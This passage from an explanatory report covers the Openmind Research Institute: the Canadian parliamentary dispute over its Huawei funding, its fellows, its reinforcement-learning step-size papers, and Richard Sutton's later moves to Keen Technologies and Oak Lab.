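The dispute reached the science committee soon after the launch. Corey Tochor, a Conservative member, moved that the committee express to the House of Commons its "deep concern with this partnership", according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Minutes of Proceedings* and the transcript on openparliament.ca. In the motion, he cited "the dangers of advanced AI falling into the wrong hands" and criticised the industry minister for failing to protect Canadians from companies such as Huawei. Tochor asked for a quick vote so that the committee could return to its witnesses, who were there on another subject.

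The motion also relied on testimony from Christian Leuprecht, a professor at the Royal Military College, that China was an "existential threat" to Canada. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research noted in its report that David Vigneault, who directed the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, called China a threat but did not call it existential.

Richard Cannings, a New Democratic member, asked to amend the motion so that Sutton would explain to the committee what the work involved and how Huawei had become part of it. He wanted members to hear from Sutton before judging him, and objected that they had only "read about this in the paper", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Cannings said he had repeatedly raised open AI research involving Huawei during the committee's study of Chinese research partnerships, but no witness had been able to speak to it.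 It is not clear how the vote went.

Cannings had a point, because the motion did not mention that Openmind would publish everything or that Huawei would own none of it. Both facts bear directly on whether AI could fall "into the wrong hands". They do not settle the question in Openmind's favour, but a committee assessing the partnership needed to ask about them.

In its later report, the committee recommended enough public research funding that universities, faculty and students would not have to rely on risky foreign money. This might have made gifts like Huawei's less tempting to professors, but the recommendation did not cover private institutes.

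The government tightened its rules on January 16, 2024, less than two months after the retreat in Banff. Under the new policy, federal agencies refuse a university's grant application in a sensitive field if any researcher on the project is affiliated with, or takes money from, a university, institute or laboratory with military or state security ties that could endanger Canada. This could in principle affect professors who take outside money, because the policy covers individual researchers as well as the university's partners. The government published a list of the organisations, but Huawei was not on it. Tochor later moved to have the industry minister explain the omission to the committee, according to the House of Commons of Canada. One possible reason is that the policy names universities, institutes and laboratories, and Huawei is a company. The policy also applies only to applications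 for federal grants, so Huawei could have made the same donation to Openmind after it took effect.

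## What became of the founding plans, 2024 to 2026

By March 2026 the Openmind Research Institute had four Research Fellows: Kris De Asis, Arsalan Sharifnassab, John Martin and Sorina Lupu. Its website linked to a research proposal from each, said the institute was growing, and invited applications. This is recognisably the network of donor-funded researchers that Sutton described at Upper Bound in 2023, but it is much smaller than DeepMind's Edmonton office, which had 27 people at its largest.

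### How the fellowship works

According to Hemmadi in September 2025, Openmind exists to let young AI researchers follow their own scientific interests without the pressures of academia or industry. Each fellow works from a personal proposal. The home page does not list the pay, length of appointment or qualifications, but directs applicants to a separate page for details. "Young" may describe the people the founders had in mind rather than a formal limit.

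Openmind fellows differ from university professors mostly in how much time they have for research. Professors have to teach and apply for grants, and their laboratories are full of students who are still learning to do research. A company can offer better pay and more resources, but it can also change its plans, as DeepMind did when it closed its Edmonton office. Openmind fellows have no teaching duties or product deadlines, but they give up any exclusive claim to their results. The institute still has to raise money, but that job falls to the people who deal with donors rather than to the researchers.

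Those donors need patience. In TalkRL's *Joseph Modayil of Openmind Research Institute @ RLC 2025* (2026), a four-minute interview from a conference at the University of Alberta, Modayil said the work could take one decade or five, though he would be surprised if there were no substantial progress within ten years. The Alberta Plan had laid out five to ten years of work.

Modayil also told TalkRL that language models are not part of how he thinks about intelligence because they "don't explain for me the intelligence of a squirrel". He accepted that animals are born with some abilities and that engineers may build some into robots, but he wants to understand how a mind grows more complex from its own trial and error.

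### The fellows

De Asis came from Sutton's circle at the University of Alberta. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024), which predates any public sign of De Asis at Openmind, addresses a small flaw in how robots count rewards. A robot's reward arrives a little after the action that earned it, but the standard formula gives that first reward full weight, however long it took to arrive. De Asis and Sutton start the discounting one step earlier. If a reward loses three quarters of its value per second, one that arrives after 40 milliseconds counts for about 95 percent of its full value, and one that arrives after a one-second stall counts for 25 percent.

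When every step lasts equally long, the change multiplies all the totals by the same number, so it doesn't affect which behaviour is best. It matters when the timing is irregular. De Asis and Sutton tested it on a simulated motorised arm whose steps varied in length and which occasionally froze for about a second. When both versions were properly tuned, the corrected one never did worse, and its advantage grew as the steps got longer.

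Sharifnassab, who has a doctorate from Sharif University of Technology in Iran, was a postdoctoral fellow in Sutton's group before joining Openmind. The home page lists Martin and Lupu and links to their proposals but does not describe their research. Both fellows commented on a paper that Sharifnassab and De Asis wrote with Sutton in 2026.

### MetaOptimize

*MetaOptimize* (Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton, 2024), the first of two papers with an Openmind affiliation, addresses how a learner should set its own step sizes, which is the problem in step 1 of the Alberta Plan. It lists Sharifnassab at both the university and Openmind, and Sutton only at the university.

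Engineers usually find a good step size by training a network many times with different values. MetaOptimize instead adjusts the step size during a single run. It is designed to lower a discounted sum of all future errors, because a step that reduces the next error can increase later ones. Future errors aren't known in advance, so after each error occurs, the learner calculates how earlier step sizes contributed to it.

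The version used in the experiments is simple. Leaving out weight decay, a standard pull of the weights toward zero, it keeps a trace h of how the weights have been moving:

h ← γ · h + (latest change in the weights)

It then compares h with the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. The step size grows if the recent movement still reduces the error and shrinks if that movement now increases the error, as in IDBD, the 1992 method that the plan listed as a candidate. IDBD is a special case of the wider framework.

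MetaOptimize also reduces the need to tune θ for each problem, which is IDBD's main weakness. It has a similar parameter, but it mostly uses the direction of the evidence rather than its size, so one setting, 0.001, worked in every experiment. The step size can still change by a factor of more than 20,000 within 10,000 steps.

Sharifnassab and colleagues began each run with a step size ten to a hundred times smaller than a good fixed one. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, every combination of methods they tested beat the corresponding method with a carefully tuned fixed step size. They also trained a language model with 15 million parameters on simple children's stories. MetaOptimize beat four other automatic methods and the tuned fixed step sizes on this task, but over 30,000 steps it did not beat an expert's hand-tuned schedule. It made each training step 13 percent slower on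 the stories and 44 percent slower on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, but it can still save time overall if it replaces dozens of trial runs.

The results provide little evidence about Openmind's intended use, because every test drew its data from a fixed source and the researchers left continual learning for later. Their default setting, γ = 1, may even hinder continual learning. At that setting the trace fades only through weight decay, so movements from long ago can keep influencing the step size after the world has changed. The plan also calls for separate step sizes for different parts of the network, which helped on CIFAR10 but not on ImageNet.

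### Intentional updates

The second paper, *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026), deals with a learner closer to the kind the Alberta Plan describes. It lists Openmind as the only affiliation for Sharifnassab and De Asis, and as one of two for Sutton. The other two researchers, Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood, are at the University of Alberta.

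Most reinforcement learning programs save their experiences and learn from random batches of them, which averages out unusual events. A streaming program learns from each experience once and then discards it. This suits a small agent in a big world, but a single unusual experience can badly disrupt the network's learning.

The usual step size fixes how far the weights move, and the effect on the network's output can be tiny or enormous. Sharifnassab and colleagues turn this around. They decide how much the output should change and work backwards to the step size. For a prediction of future reward, the rule in its simplest form is:

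α = η / ‖g‖²

Here α is the step size, η is the fraction of the error to remove, and g is the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to each weight. Suppose a program predicts 10, the target is 14 and η is 0.5, so the prediction should move to 12. If ‖g‖² is 4, the right step size is 0.125. If ‖g‖² is 100, it is 0.005. If the program still used 0.125 in the second case, its prediction would jump from 10 to 60, by the same approximation.

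Choosing actions has no target to aim at, so the method controls how much the probability of the chosen action changes. If an action turns out better than expected, it becomes more likely in proportion to how much better it was. A typical difference between the actual and expected result changes the probability by a standard amount.

The researchers tested this on simulated walking robots, other control tasks and Atari games, with 30 runs each. They compared it with StreamAC, an earlier streaming method that Elsayed and Mahmood helped develop. StreamAC relies on several aids, one of which rescales rewards to a convenient range. The table gives average scores on four walking tasks, first with all the aids and then without reward scaling.

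| Task | New method | StreamAC | New method, no reward scaling | StreamAC, no reward scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,513 | 4,898 | 5,423 | 558 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,064 | 4,830 | 3,986 | 573 |
| Hopper | 2,254 | 2,113 | 2,094 | 295 |
| Humanoid | 6,227 | 4,920 | 5,534 | 1,011 |

With all the aids in place, the new method improves only modestly on StreamAC, except on the humanoid. Without reward scaling, StreamAC's performance collapses, while the new method's mostly holds up. This matters because the designers of an agent meant for an unfamiliar world can't know in advance how large its rewards will be. But the new method still depends on other aids. When the researchers stopped normalising its sensory inputs, its score on the humanoid fell from 6,227 to 718.

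Sharifnassab and colleagues also used a simplified version of the method on three of the robots to check whether updates changed predictions by the intended amount. About 98 percent of the changes were between 0.88 and 1.07 times the intended size. The program runs on a single ordinary processor. One update of SAC, a widely used method that learns from stored batches, takes more than 100 times as much computation. On several tasks, the new method performed nearly as well as programs that store their experience.

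Some problems remain. Learning was unstable on one task, turning an object with a finger, until the researchers chose smaller values of η. An update that is the right size for the current situation can also cause large, unwanted changes in the program's responses to other situations. The tests used standard benchmarks with fixed rules, so they show that streaming learning can be stable and need little computation, but not that it can continue for a lifetime.

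Both papers concern step sizes, which belong to the early part of the plan. That fits Sutton's own progress, since he told Hemmadi in 2025, three years after publishing the plan, that he was still on step 1. Neither paper deals with planning or agents that invent their own subtasks. The founders have kept their word on openness with both papers, which are free to read and have public code.

### People and money

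Modayil has gone from research scientist in the team of three to president and research director. Donna Wong is operations manager, doing the work that Melanie Marvin did in 2023. The March 2026 website no longer lists Marvin, and there is no record of when or why Marvin left.

The website names two board members, Allen Lau and Omar Rana. It lists Sutton and Goebel only as founders, although both sat on the first board. They may have stepped down, or they may still be members but be listed under the more distinguished title. If they did leave, the board has fewer University of Alberta professors than it started with, which would make it more independent of the researchers it supports.

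There is little public information about Openmind's funding after Huawei's gift. Modayil said the institute was funded by donors but did not name any. Sutton was helping to raise more money in September 2025, and Openmind still welcomed financial support on its home page in March 2026. The call for new fellows suggests that Openmind had money or expected some, but it does not show whether Huawei gave again or the institute found a second large donor. Neither Hemmadi nor Openmind's home page mentions a retreat after Banff or a location outside Edmonton.

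### Sutton at Keen Technologies

Sutton never gave Openmind his full attention. On September 25, 2023, two months before the retreat in Banff, he announced at Amii's headquarters that he was joining Keen Technologies to lead its research. John Carmack, the lead programmer of the video games Doom and Quake and a former chief technology officer of the headset maker Oculus, had founded the company the year before. According to Snyder, it had five people and had raised US$20 million from investors including Sequoia Capital and Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify.

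Keen aimed to develop the basic algorithms for general intelligence by 2030. Carmack hoped to have a prototype with the abilities of a toddler around then, but admitted that "we don't even have line of sight" to it. Sutton and Carmack both complained of groupthink in AI, so Keen and Openmind attracted Sutton for much the same reason, although Keen had investors to repay.

By September 2025, Sutton was working on the Alberta Plan at Keen, Amii and the university. Hemmadi mentions Openmind separately, as something Sutton was raising money for. This suggests that Sutton was more a patron than a working member, though the 2026 paper shows that he also did research with the fellows.

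### Oak Lab

On July 13, 2026, Sutton and Khurram Javed announced that they were leaving Keen to found Oak Lab. Sutton praised Carmack and wrote that he and Javed had "broken away to start our own startup", according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). He considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need fundamentally new ideas.

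Oak Lab's algorithms learn from experience as it happens, without storing or replaying it. Cole (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that the company's "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. A human brain uses about that much power. So far the agent is an ambition, and the walking robots in Openmind's streaming experiments are very far from it in scale.

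Oak Lab overlaps heavily with Openmind. Oak is also the name of the architecture in step 11 of the Alberta Plan. Sharifnassab and De Asis work on streaming methods of the kind Oak Lab needs, and Javed commented on their 2026 paper. Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton also wrote together about step sizes in 2024.

The two organisations differ mainly in their obligations to others. Openmind is a nonprofit that has promised to publish everything. Oak Lab is a startup, and Cole mentions no such promise and no investors. Sutton dislikes intellectual property, so Oak Lab will probably be open to some degree, but his opinion does not bind the company as Openmind's published policy binds the institute. Oak Lab can use anything Openmind publishes without paying, but Openmind has no similar right to Oak Lab's work. Openmind's founders accepted this kind of arrangement in 2023, when they expected fellows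 to start companies, though the first prominent example came from one of the founders.

Oak Lab could also compete with Openmind for Sutton's time and for the few researchers who share his views. The 2026 paper still listed Openmind among his affiliations in April. It is not publicly known whether his role changed after July. Modayil runs the institute and directs its research, so the daily work need not suffer if Sutton steps back. Fundraising might suffer, because Sutton, a Turing Award winner, would have less time to approach donors while raising money for his own company.
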